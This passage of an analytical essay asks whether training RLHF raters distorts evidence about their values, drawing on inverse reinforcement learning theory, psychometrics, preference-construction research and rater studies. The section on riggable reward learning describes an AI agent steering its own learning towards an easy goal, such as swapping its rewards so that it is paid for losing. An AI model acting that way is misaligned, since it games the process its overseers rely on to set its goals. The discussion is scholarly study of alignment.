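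Collecting more labels, or more varied ones, cannot show which values and which rule produced them unless the learner makes further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. The result applies to labels because giving a label is also something a person does.

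Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner represents everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including skill, bias and error. The planner maps a reward function to a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly.

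The theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ when given $R$. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ no matter which reward function it receives, called the indifferent planner. This planner is compatible with every $R$, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Most of the paper explains why preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such planners. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere is about as simple as an explanation can be, because describing it takes little more than describing the behaviour. The same is true of the explanation that a person perfectly pursues the goal of doing exactly what they do. And for any sensible explanation, there is another of about equal length in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

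The paper uses a poker hand as an example. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to like her, have judged from his confidence that he will win, and be happy to let him. Opposite goals lead to the same action in this hand, so an observer would have to know how Alice reached her decision to tell which goal she has.

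People often infer what others want and agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to err, which they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and add that an account of someone's values and errors would also contain information about the culture, personality and history of whoever drew it up. The same applies to ordinary RLHF. The learner inferred a dislike of coins from the punctual rater's labels because of its own preference model. Even a designer who refuses to train raters has to assume a rule for interpreting their labels, and the inferred values will partly reflect that rule.

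If behaviour cannot reveal both $p$ and $R$, training raters is attractive because the designer can try to fix $p$ herself, by teaching people how to choose instead of guessing how they do. Supplying the values in the delivery game lets the researchers check that people have learned $p$ before anyone relies on it in a task where $R$ is unknown.

Even a designer who knows $p$ can tell two reward functions apart only if they lead to different labels under $p$ on at least some of the clips she shows. The indifferent planner fails this condition completely. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper uses this planner as a device in a proof, but the score sheet puts it into practice, because raters who follow the sheet give the same labels whatever their values. The designer would know exactly how her raters choose but could learn nothing about their values from their choices.

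The theorem also applies to raters after training. If partial return predicts their labels well, they may be adding up their own valuations, which happen to resemble the designer's, or they may be applying the designer's table. No label could have distinguished these explanations in the delivery game, because the values the researchers asked people to adopt were the same numbers as the points in the table.

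Labels from before and after training also can't show whether raters' values changed. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour changes after someone else intervenes. The person may still be rational and now want something different, or may want the same things as before but have been overridden by the intervention. Both explanations fit everything the person does. For raters, the first is value change and the second is substitution. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling an intervention an override when it leads the person to do badly by their original reward function, but they admit that this definition has no natural baseline. Under it, failing to make an irrational person perfectly rational would also count as overriding them.

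### A causal test of validity

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem since they began testing intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly either. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test measures an attribute when the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcome. They thought a prevailing theory of validity paid too much attention to correlation and too little to causes.

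Fit is a correlational measure, because it doesn't depend on why the labels agree with the model. On the causal account, whether labels measure a rater's values depends on what would happen to the labels if her values were different. Under the score sheet, a punctual rater would give the same labels if she became a collector, so her labels don't measure her values even at 88% fit. When raters instead add up their own valuations on clips that reach the goal, the same change would reverse her usual choice. On the short clips, her labels would respond to a change in how much she likes coins but not in how much she minds delay, so they measure part of what she cares about.

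The test does not catch the other two routes, value change and selection. After value change, the rater's new values cause her labels, so the labels pass. After selection, each remaining label also passes. The labels are valid measurements in both cases, but a designer can still draw a false conclusion about whose values, or values from what time, they measure.

In *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, the psychologist McCullough (2017) distinguishes two ways of failing the test. There may be good reason to think that a trait exists but not that it causes the readings, or it may be unclear whether the trait exists at all. The second problem may arise for real raters, but it didn't for the punctual rater and the collector, because they were invented with definite values.

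### When the designer can choose the result

The score sheet is also odd because the designer could have predicted the learner's conclusion before anyone labelled anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions for this kind of problem. The paper is about an AI agent that learns its goal while acting, and so might act in ways that steer itself towards an easy goal. The definitions extend naturally to a designer if her choice of training takes the place of the agent's actions.

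Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1, so the child would do better to end up wanting to be a banker. Suppose first that the parents agree, though the child doesn't know on what. Asking either of them then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, the probability of each reward function after a history $h$ of actions and observations must satisfy

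$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. The right reward function depends only on the world, and all that the child's questions can do is help to find out which world it is.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Choosing whom to ask is choosing the career. The process is riggable, which means that the reward function the child should expect to end up with depends on what the child does. To be unriggable, the average

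$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$ the child could follow, and must remain so from any later point onwards. Armstrong and colleagues remark that in the riggable case the child isn't really learning at all.

The score sheet is riggable in this way. The designer can expect the learner to find that a coin is worth whatever value she puts on the sheet, whether 1 or 3. When raters add up their own valuations instead, the result depends on facts about them that predate her choice of method. An uninfluenceable procedure would also give the same reward function whether she taught raters partial return or regret, provided each set of labels went to a learner with the matching model and the clips were varied enough.

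Checking that training leaves the average result unchanged is not enough, as a counterexample from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

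Something similar could happen with raters. If a question were so badly worded that everyone picked the clip they liked *less*, the learner would mistake every collector for a punctual rater and vice versa. In a group with equal numbers of each, it would still correctly find half of each, so comparing group averages before and after the rewording would not reveal that it had misread every individual.

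The argument extends to designers only in part. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the danger comes from an agent that gains by steering its own learning. Under some conditions, it will do so even when it is sure to lose by every standard it might adopt. A designer doesn't receive the learned reward, and her incentives are weaker and more ordinary. Good fit makes a dataset look clean, and a simple preference model saves work. She could also write the wrong number on a score sheet without any motive.

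### A formula that came to fit

In *An Equation and its Worlds*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) traced a well-documented case in which people used a formula and the world then came to fit it better. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, an option being the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year.

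At first the formula described option prices in Chicago rather badly, but by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies were too small to matter economically. MacKenzie attributes this partly to Black selling traders sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used the sheets to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others on the same share, then sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed prices towards the formula. Some of the formula's assumptions also became more realistic. For example, it assumed that investors could borrow freely, and regulators later let the exchange's market makers finance their hedges entirely with borrowed money if the hedges stayed close to what the theory recommended. The fit got worse again after the crash of October 1987.

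MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, concluded that option pricing theory had succeeded because markets changed to suit it, not because it had discovered existing patterns. The parallel with raters is close, since in both cases people use a sheet or procedure derived from a model, and the model then predicts their behaviour better. The improved fit therefore doesn't prove that the model was right about people all along.

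*Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) challenges MacKenzie's account of the cause. It compares the implied volatility of modern options with that of options from the 1870s, a century before the formula. Implied volatility is the amount of fluctuation in the share price that one has to put into the formula to get the price traders actually paid. It followed much the same patterns in both periods, but its level was higher in the nineteenth century. For a share whose price actually fluctuated by 30% a year, Mixon estimated an implied volatility of 54% in the nineteenth century and 36% on a modern exchange. Prices came closer to the formula as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so he attributed the change mainly to the exchange and partly to the formula.

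An objection similar to his applies to the raters. People who learned a preference model also got extra practice and answered a different question, and both could have contributed to the rise in fit. That would change the explanation of the rise, but the rise still wouldn't be evidence about their values.

A more important difference is that a mistaken preference model could keep its good fit for much longer than a mistaken pricing formula could. In a later book, *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie denies that traders could have made just any formula true by using it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices that were half or double the right ones, traders who relied on them would have steadily lost money to others, and the formula would soon have fallen out of use. Raters lose nothing by applying a score sheet that lists a coin as worth 2 when they think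 it is worth 1, and nobody can make a profit by pointing out the error. People may eventually complain about the AI system that learned from the labels, but by then the error will be hard to trace.

Labels also differ from option prices because the designer wants them as evidence of something else, what the raters care about. Traders who adopted the formula changed the prices it was meant to describe, and anyone could still observe those prices directly. A score sheet changes only the labels, and what the raters care about may be exactly what it was before.

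Using a model can also produce behaviour that contradicts it, and MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes cases of this with financial models. Training could backfire in the same way if, for example, calculating regret by hand tired people so much that they chose worse than they would have by instinct. Fatigue may have had a milder effect on the regret trainees in the spaceship game, whose fit merely failed to improve. The score sheet is more dangerous because it does improve the fit, so the designer has no such failure to notice.

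### Every measurement needs instructions

Defenders of training can reasonably reply that no label is uninstructed. Somebody chose the clips, decided where to cut them and wrote "Which path do you prefer?", and each rater had to decide what that question meant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to earlier findings that people change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes set aside their own judgment to teach it the norms they think it should have. If untrained raters already follow some rule, the designer is choosing between a rule she knows and one she doesn't. On this view, it is a mistake to call labels contaminated just because the raters were trained.

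The answer is right about instructions in general. When an optician tells a patient to cover one eye and read the lowest line they can, the instruction changes what the patient says, and it makes the result depend more on eyesight and less on what the patient thought the test was about. But an optician could also train the patient by reading the letters out beforehand and having them practise until they got them all right. That training would make the answers consistent, and it would also make them the same for patients with good eyesight and patients with poor eyesight.

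So the fact that a designer instructed her raters doesn't show whether she corrupted the evidence about their values. "Add up what each move and each coin is worth to you" leaves the values to the rater, like asking a patient to cover one eye in an eye test. "Use this table of points" supplies the values, which is more like reading the letters out to the patient. The partial return trainees' question about the "score so far" could leave the values to the rater or supply them, depending on whose points the rater adds up.

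A designer who tells raters to ignore whatever happens after the clip must also show them clips in which the things they care about happen. If both clips have the same number of moves and stop short of the goal, a rater who follows that instruction perfectly has no way to show that she wants to reach the goal quickly.

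## Are there settled values for the training to leave undisturbed?

A real rater may have no view about what a coin is worth until someone shows her two clips, unlike the invented punctual rater and collector. In that case, she would have no settled value for training to disturb.

Economists traditionally assume that people already have preferences when they face a choice, but many psychologists think that people often form a preference when asked for one, and that the way they are asked partly determines what it is. Some of the earliest evidence for this view came from studies of gambles, where inconsistencies are easy to see.

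### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets like this one. The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named a price for each bet on its own.

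Someone with a settled view of what each bet is worth should put the higher price on the one she chose. In the first experiment, 173 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The table gives the rates of both kinds of reversal, calculated from the published frequencies.

| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet: share of cases with a higher price for the long shot | Chose the long shot: share of cases with a higher price for the safe bet |
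|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Random slips can't explain this pattern. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet in a share $p$ of cases, and slip at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that the results of the first experiment would then require

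$$p(1-p) = 0.295$$

which is impossible, because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25. The preference models in RLHF have a similar structure, with one fixed set of values and some random error on top.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to the way people handle each task. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the second experiment, the amounts people could win affected only their prices, and the amounts they could lose affected only their choices. A follow-up paper by the pair, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

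After the real bets, the experimenter interviewed eleven of the fourteen participants and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If pointing out the inconsistency didn't work, he explained how someone could exploit it. The experimenter could sell a participant the long shot at the participant's own high price, let the participant swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that bet back at the participant's own low price, and start again. Six people changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this scheme. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who gave way may have noticed a mistake, or they may have formed a new preference under pressure from the experimenter, and their revised answers would look the same in either case.

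In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic drew the general conclusion from two decades of such results that people have no complete, pre-existing ranking to reveal, as Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it.

Training raters to follow partial return asks them to add up the rewards in each clip instead of choosing the clip they prefer. Adding might measure a clip's worth more precisely than a quick comparison does, if the clip had one fixed worth to the rater. But people who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other don't have a single worth for each bet that both tasks measure. A trained rater may likewise give a different answer because she is doing a different task.

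### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Inconsistency at least gives a warning. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a case without one, in which people's answers are consistent with each other but depend on an accident.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether either answer would lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which of the two they wanted more even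 though they apparently didn't know how much they wanted either.

The researchers then played an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, to 132 people for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would want for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The people who had started with 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had started with 50 cents asked for 60. Within each group, people asked for more money to hear longer noises, and the ratios between the prices were much the same in both groups. After nine rounds, the two groups' prices were no closer together.

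Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices. Something arbitrary determines the first answer, which then guides later ones. Someone who remembers her earlier answers and avoids contradicting them will appear to have had a scale of prices in mind from the start. We therefore can't tell from consistent answers alone whether a person already had settled values or settled on them a few minutes ago.

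The same thing could happen with coins. Suppose a developer opens one labelling session by asking whether a coin justifies one extra move, and another by asking whether it justifies five. If raters treat their first answer as a precedent, each session will produce labels that are consistent, repeatable and easy to fit. The learner might estimate that a coin is worth about one move to the first group and about four to the second. Neither dataset would look faulty on its own, and only comparing them would show that the opening question had affected the labels.

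One might object that RLHF uses comparisons, not prices, and some of the results suggest that comparisons are more stable. The number that changed people's price for the noise did not change where they ranked it in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. It also did not significantly change how many people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise.

The last experiment in the series makes the reply less reassuring. People compared the noise with drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, with no prices involved. Half first considered whether they would rather have the drink or one minute of noise, and the other half considered three minutes. The first group then accepted up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second group up to 162. A learner would infer that the second group found the drink about twice as bad relative to the noise.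 Reward functions consist largely of exchange rates like this one, such as how many moves a coin is worth.

Agreement between people can also be arbitrary. In another experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against one another to be paid for hearing the noise, with every bid on display. The bids within each group converged over the rounds, but around a level that depended on the number the group had started with. The average payment was 59 cents in the groups that started high and 8 cents in those that started low. Raters given the same training may likewise agree because of the training, though developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good labels.

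People may not have settled even whether something has positive or negative value to them. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had tried a sample of it.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found no effect of random numbers on what people would pay for any of six products. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reported that one of the noise experiments failed to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new numbers were entirely consistent with the old ones. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness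 of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three more experiments on consumer products and found strong effects, near the middle of the range from earlier studies. Differences in procedure did not explain why the earlier studies had disagreed.

A larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results on how numbers influence later judgments. It finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number is random or when people have an incentive to answer well. The product experiment had both features, so the gap between $16 and $56 probably overstates what a random number usually does. But if an irrelevant number can shift valuations even slightly while keeping them orderly, their orderliness doesn't prove that they existed beforehand.

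### Discovering a preference

In 1979, the economists Charles Plott and David Grether repeated the preference reversal experiments under conditions meant to rule out explanations such as weak incentives and confusion, and the reversals persisted. Plott still came to defend a version of the traditional view. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have consistent preferences but don't yet know how to act on them in an unfamiliar task. Their first answers are impulsive and partly random. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices settle into a pattern that reflects what they wanted all along.

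Discovery and construction both predict that answers will become steadier with experience, but they differ over where the answers should settle. If people are discovering what they want, those who start from different numbers should end up in the same place. The people who priced the noise did not, even in auctions with real payments. Plott's supporters could reply that nine rounds are few, and that nothing in the experiment told people whether they had accepted too little money to listen to the noise. But the results give no sign that a longer session would have closed the gap.

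If Plott is right about raters, some training could improve the evidence about their values by giving them practice in acting on what they already want. Whether it did would depend on the source of the feedback. Someone who drives the van herself and finds a detour tedious learns something about her own preferences. In the delivery game's training, however, the corrections came from a preference model the researchers had chosen. Raters corrected this way would probably come to give the model's answers even if their own preferences differed, so their growing consistency wouldn't be evidence that they had discovered what they want.

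Few researchers think that people's values are all stored or all constructed. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe the usual position as a middle one, in which consumers construct their preferences when a kind of choice is new to them. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, set out the range of possibilities in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one extreme, people have a ready answer to any question about their values. At the other, they have only a few basic values and, except on very familiar questions, must work out everything else from those. Between the two, Fischhoff placed people with stable but partial perspectives, who have settled views on some aspects of an issue but have never thought through how those views fit together.

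The middle position describes raters well. A person may be certain that a delivery van should not run over a sheep, be fairly sure that sooner is better than later, and have no view on how many moves a coin is worth. Training could leave the first two views undisturbed, but on the value of a coin the person has no existing view to preserve.

### The agent inside the rater

Economists who advise governments have a problem much like the learner's. They want to give people what they prefer, but people's choices depend on things like the order of dishes in a cafeteria. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) called the usual solution "preference purification". The economist treats the influence of layout, inattention and weak will as error, subtracts it, and takes what is left as the person's true preference. In their view, an economist who does this is picturing a person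 as a perfectly rational agent that always knows what it wants, inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes.

They objected that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. A customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. With unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control, he could see that the layout was influencing him, but he couldn't tell from that whether he prefers cake or fruit. Better reasoning would correct a false belief about what was in the cake, but it need not give him a preference that stays the same wherever the cake is placed.

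Daniel Hausman, a philosopher whom they had counted among the purifiers, replied in the same year that this work doesn't require belief in an inner agent. An economist who discounts a mistaken choice only asks what the person would have preferred without the mistake, because that is better evidence of what would be good for him. Hausman's reply is convincing where the mistake is easy to name. If a customer with a nut allergy didn't know that a cake contained nuts, we need no theory of his mind to say that he didn't want that cake. The cafeteria case is harder, because the customer has no false beliefs about either dish.

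The hidden reward function in RLHF closely resembles the inner agent, because it gives every step an exact value, is consistent and doesn't depend on the question. The rater's inconsistencies and other irregularities go into the preference model, which corresponds to the shell. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person in the same way, into a reward function and a planner. Economists purify choices after people have made them, whereas a designer who trains her raters tries to repair the shell itself, so that their answers show the inner agent's preferences more clearly.

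This picture is common in research on AI alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 87% relied on maximising some measure of utility. The researchers collected the papers by following citations to four works on learning from human feedback and related methods, so the sample leans towards people who would make these assumptions.

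The claim that training leaves the raters' own reward function alone is meaningful only if that function exists apart from their labels, and the claim then needs evidence from outside those labels. An engineer could answer, as many economists do, that the reward function is only a convenient summary of people's choices and doesn't describe their minds. That is a respectable way to build a system that predicts choices. But if a reward function is just whatever best summarises someone's labels under a given preference model, training that changes the labels will usually change the function too.

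Hausman's approach suggests that defenders of training would do better to claim that trained raters give answers closer to those they would endorse after careful thought. This claim doesn't require an inner agent, and researchers could test it by showing raters their answers from before and after training and asking which they stand by. Answers that agree with partial return wouldn't settle the question, since raters can follow that rule while only partly accepting it.

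### Raters who judge AI replies

Bets, noises and cafeteria dishes are quite different from what raters judge in RLHF, but two studies from 2026 looked for unsettled preferences in the judgments that train AI systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In the first, PRISM, people sometimes rated an identical exchange more than once. One person rated a simple hello and a polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. The researchers picked three pairs of requests that seemed to differ only in wording. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

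The typical result was less dramatic. When people rated two equivalent requests, their scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. A single researcher decided which requests counted as equivalent, and raters may have seen differences the researcher did not. Even so, many of the ratings seem to reflect at least a rough view of the matter.

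The study's best-known finding is that dropping inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. Then they split the raters at the median inconsistency. To imitate the small panels that developers use, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether most scored it above 50.

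An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. It doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so 17 changes would be about 11%, and the two counts together would be just under 19%. The 18.6% may therefore include verdicts that changed when the researchers dropped the *more* consistent raters.

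A more serious problem is that a consistent rater's scores can also vary within a theme. Someone who sees little harm in a question about preventing self-injury, but great harm in a request for methods, will give the two very different scores, which may be a sign of careful reading. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing that half therefore clearly selects against lenient raters, whether or not their answers were unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

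*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped for another. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a public RLHF dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead presented the rejected reply as their choice. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without comment. In 42 cases, people justified the swapped reply with details found only in that reply. One participant rejected an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate when it was shown as their choice.

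These results don't show that the participants had no preferences. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the reply that the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen, so they had evidently retained something about their first choice. Another 71 explanations were too vague to attribute to either reply. The page showed only one reply, without its original label, so participants had to rely on memory to catch the swap. Some who noticed may not have bothered to object. Wu also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, which would have tested more directly whether the preference was stable.

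The participants had made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded them correctly, so the 91% does not mean that 91% of RLHF labels are wrong. The experiment bears more directly on whether people can vouch for their own labels afterwards. If a designer asks trained raters whether their answers still express their own views, a confident yes is weaker evidence than it seems.

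In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a training set by computer and measured how well the resulting reward models predicted untouched labels. With 30% of the labels reversed at random, the smaller of two models lost only 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate lowered accuracy far more, and those are the pairs on which people are least likely to have a settled view. A dataset could therefore contain many labels that raters would have given differently on another day, and this would be hard to detect from the usual accuracy figure.

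### What would count as corruption?

If raters have stored values, corruption means that their labels, or the values themselves, have moved away from the values they held before training. Even if untrained labels are messy, we can still ask whether trained labels are closer to the stored values or further away. In Plott's version of this view, first answers may be a poor guide to those values, so a difference between a rater's labels before and after training isn't corruption in itself.

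If raters construct their values while answering, there are no earlier values to compare their answers with. No interface would be neutral, because even an untrained rater would build her answer from whatever the screen makes prominent. Some methods could still be better than others. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences: Towards a Building Code* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compare measuring preferences to architecture instead of archaeology. On that comparison, a method can be judged by how soundly raters construct their answers, even though there is no earlier preference for those answers to match.

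Their building code is a set of guidelines for helping people avoid common faults when they form a preference, such as overlooking a goal that matters to them, avoiding a hard trade-off, or giving too much weight to the feature that is easiest to express in numbers. By this standard, one can criticise training for partial return without knowing what raters valued beforehand. It tells them to disregard where the vehicle is heading, which many of them would consider important if they thought about it. A score sheet is worse, because the rater only does a calculation and never considers what matters to her. Training for regret does better on this point because it asks raters to think about the rest of the journey, although tired raters may start to take shortcuts.

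Loss and substitution thus remain faults even if values are constructed. Selection does too, because a dataset that leaves out the lenient raters represents fewer people, however the remaining raters formed their views. Value change is the exception, because if a rater had no value for a coin before the training, the new value doesn't replace an old one, and we can judge only how she acquired it.

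The weakness of the building code is that whoever writes it can influence what raters conclude by deciding which goals they should keep in mind. Payne, Bettman and Schkade's guidelines mostly concern procedure, such as making sure that people consider several goals, which limits this influence without removing it. Two procedures could also satisfy the code and still give opposite answers, as choosing and pricing did with the bets. The rater would then have no single preference between the two clips, and a standard reward function can't express that.

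On Fischhoff's middle view, both standards apply to the same person, such as the rater who is certain about sheep but has no opinion about coins. If training leads her to count a coin as worth one move, the training should be judged by whether she had a fair chance to think that over. If it leads her to pick a clip in which the van hits a sheep, because that clip has the higher score so far, the training has overridden a value she already had.

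## Does questioning people change what they go on to say and do?

A rater who forms a view of what a coin is worth while answering a question may keep that view afterwards. Medical researchers worry about a similar problem. A trial of an exercise programme usually asks people how much they exercise, and if the questions alone lead some of them to exercise more, the trial will misjudge the programme. Researchers call this measurement reactivity. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, the plan for a project on the problem, lists changes in behaviour, emotion and belief as forms of it.

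A change in a rater's answers is different from a change in her attitudes or her later behaviour. Suppose a rater has just learned to choose clips by partial return. She now picks the clip with more coins, so her answer has changed. If she also cares more about coins than she did before the training, her attitude has changed. If she then drives the van herself and takes detours to collect coins, her behaviour has changed too.

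Her answers can change while her driving and attitude stay the same, because she may follow the rule only when somebody is asking. Her driving could also change out of habit, without any change in what she wants. Only a change in her attitude counts as a change in her values. If only her answers changed, the problem is loss or substitution.

### How much a question changes behaviour

Most of the research is about later behaviour. By the 1970s, researchers had found that interviewing people about whether they intended to vote changed how likely they were to vote. Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

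Typical effects are much smaller. Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests with about 55,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06. If half of an unquestioned group would do something, the larger effect raises that share to roughly 60%, and the smaller one raises it to between 52% and 53%.

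| Evidence | Size of the evidence | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 116 tests | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 116 tests and 18 estimated ones | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 43 trials | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Trials without a preregistered plan | 37 trials | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
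| Trials with a preregistered plan | 6 trials | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Wood and colleagues saw signs of it and estimated what 18 missing studies would have shown, which lowered the average effect to 0.15. The preregistered trials, whose researchers published a plan before collecting data, are a stronger reason for doubt. These trials account for more than half of the participants in the newer review, and on average they found no effect. Their results varied, however, so an average near zero could hide real effects in some settings. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent, though they accept that publication bias could have produced it.

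A labelling session is more like a laboratory study than a postal questionnaire, and effects were larger in laboratory studies, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.17 in field studies. Wood and colleagues had suspected that people in a laboratory would feel pressure to act in line with what they had just said.

The effects also shrank with time. Wood and colleagues estimate that an effect measured two months after the question would be about 0.2 smaller than one measured the same day, a drop equal to most of the average effect. Some studies have reported much longer-lasting changes. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later. But few studies have followed one behaviour over several intervals, and their results conflict.

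Questioning people could have a lasting effect on their behaviour without changing their values. A question may bring to mind an attitude they already had, so that they act on it more often. Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation or the others they tested, so the cause remains unknown.

They also found no clear sign that questioning affects people more when the behaviour is unfamiliar, though one might expect this if people construct their preferences on the spot. The average effect was 0.26 for behaviours new to people and 0.14 for behaviours they knew well, but only nine tests involved the latter, and the difference could be chance.

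### Many similar questions in a row

Raters answer many questions. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, each trainee labelled 50 pairs of clips after practising on 18. Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for the changes that repeated interviews cause in people or their answers. Someone interviewed several times about politics may start to follow the news, which changes what she thinks. She may also notice that every "yes" leads to ten more questions and start answering "no", which changes only what she reports.

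Raters could develop similar shortcuts. After thirty pairs, a tired rater might stop adding up moves and just count coins, and the learner would overestimate what coins are worth to her. She might also stick to her early answers to stay consistent, as people apparently did when they priced an unpleasant noise.

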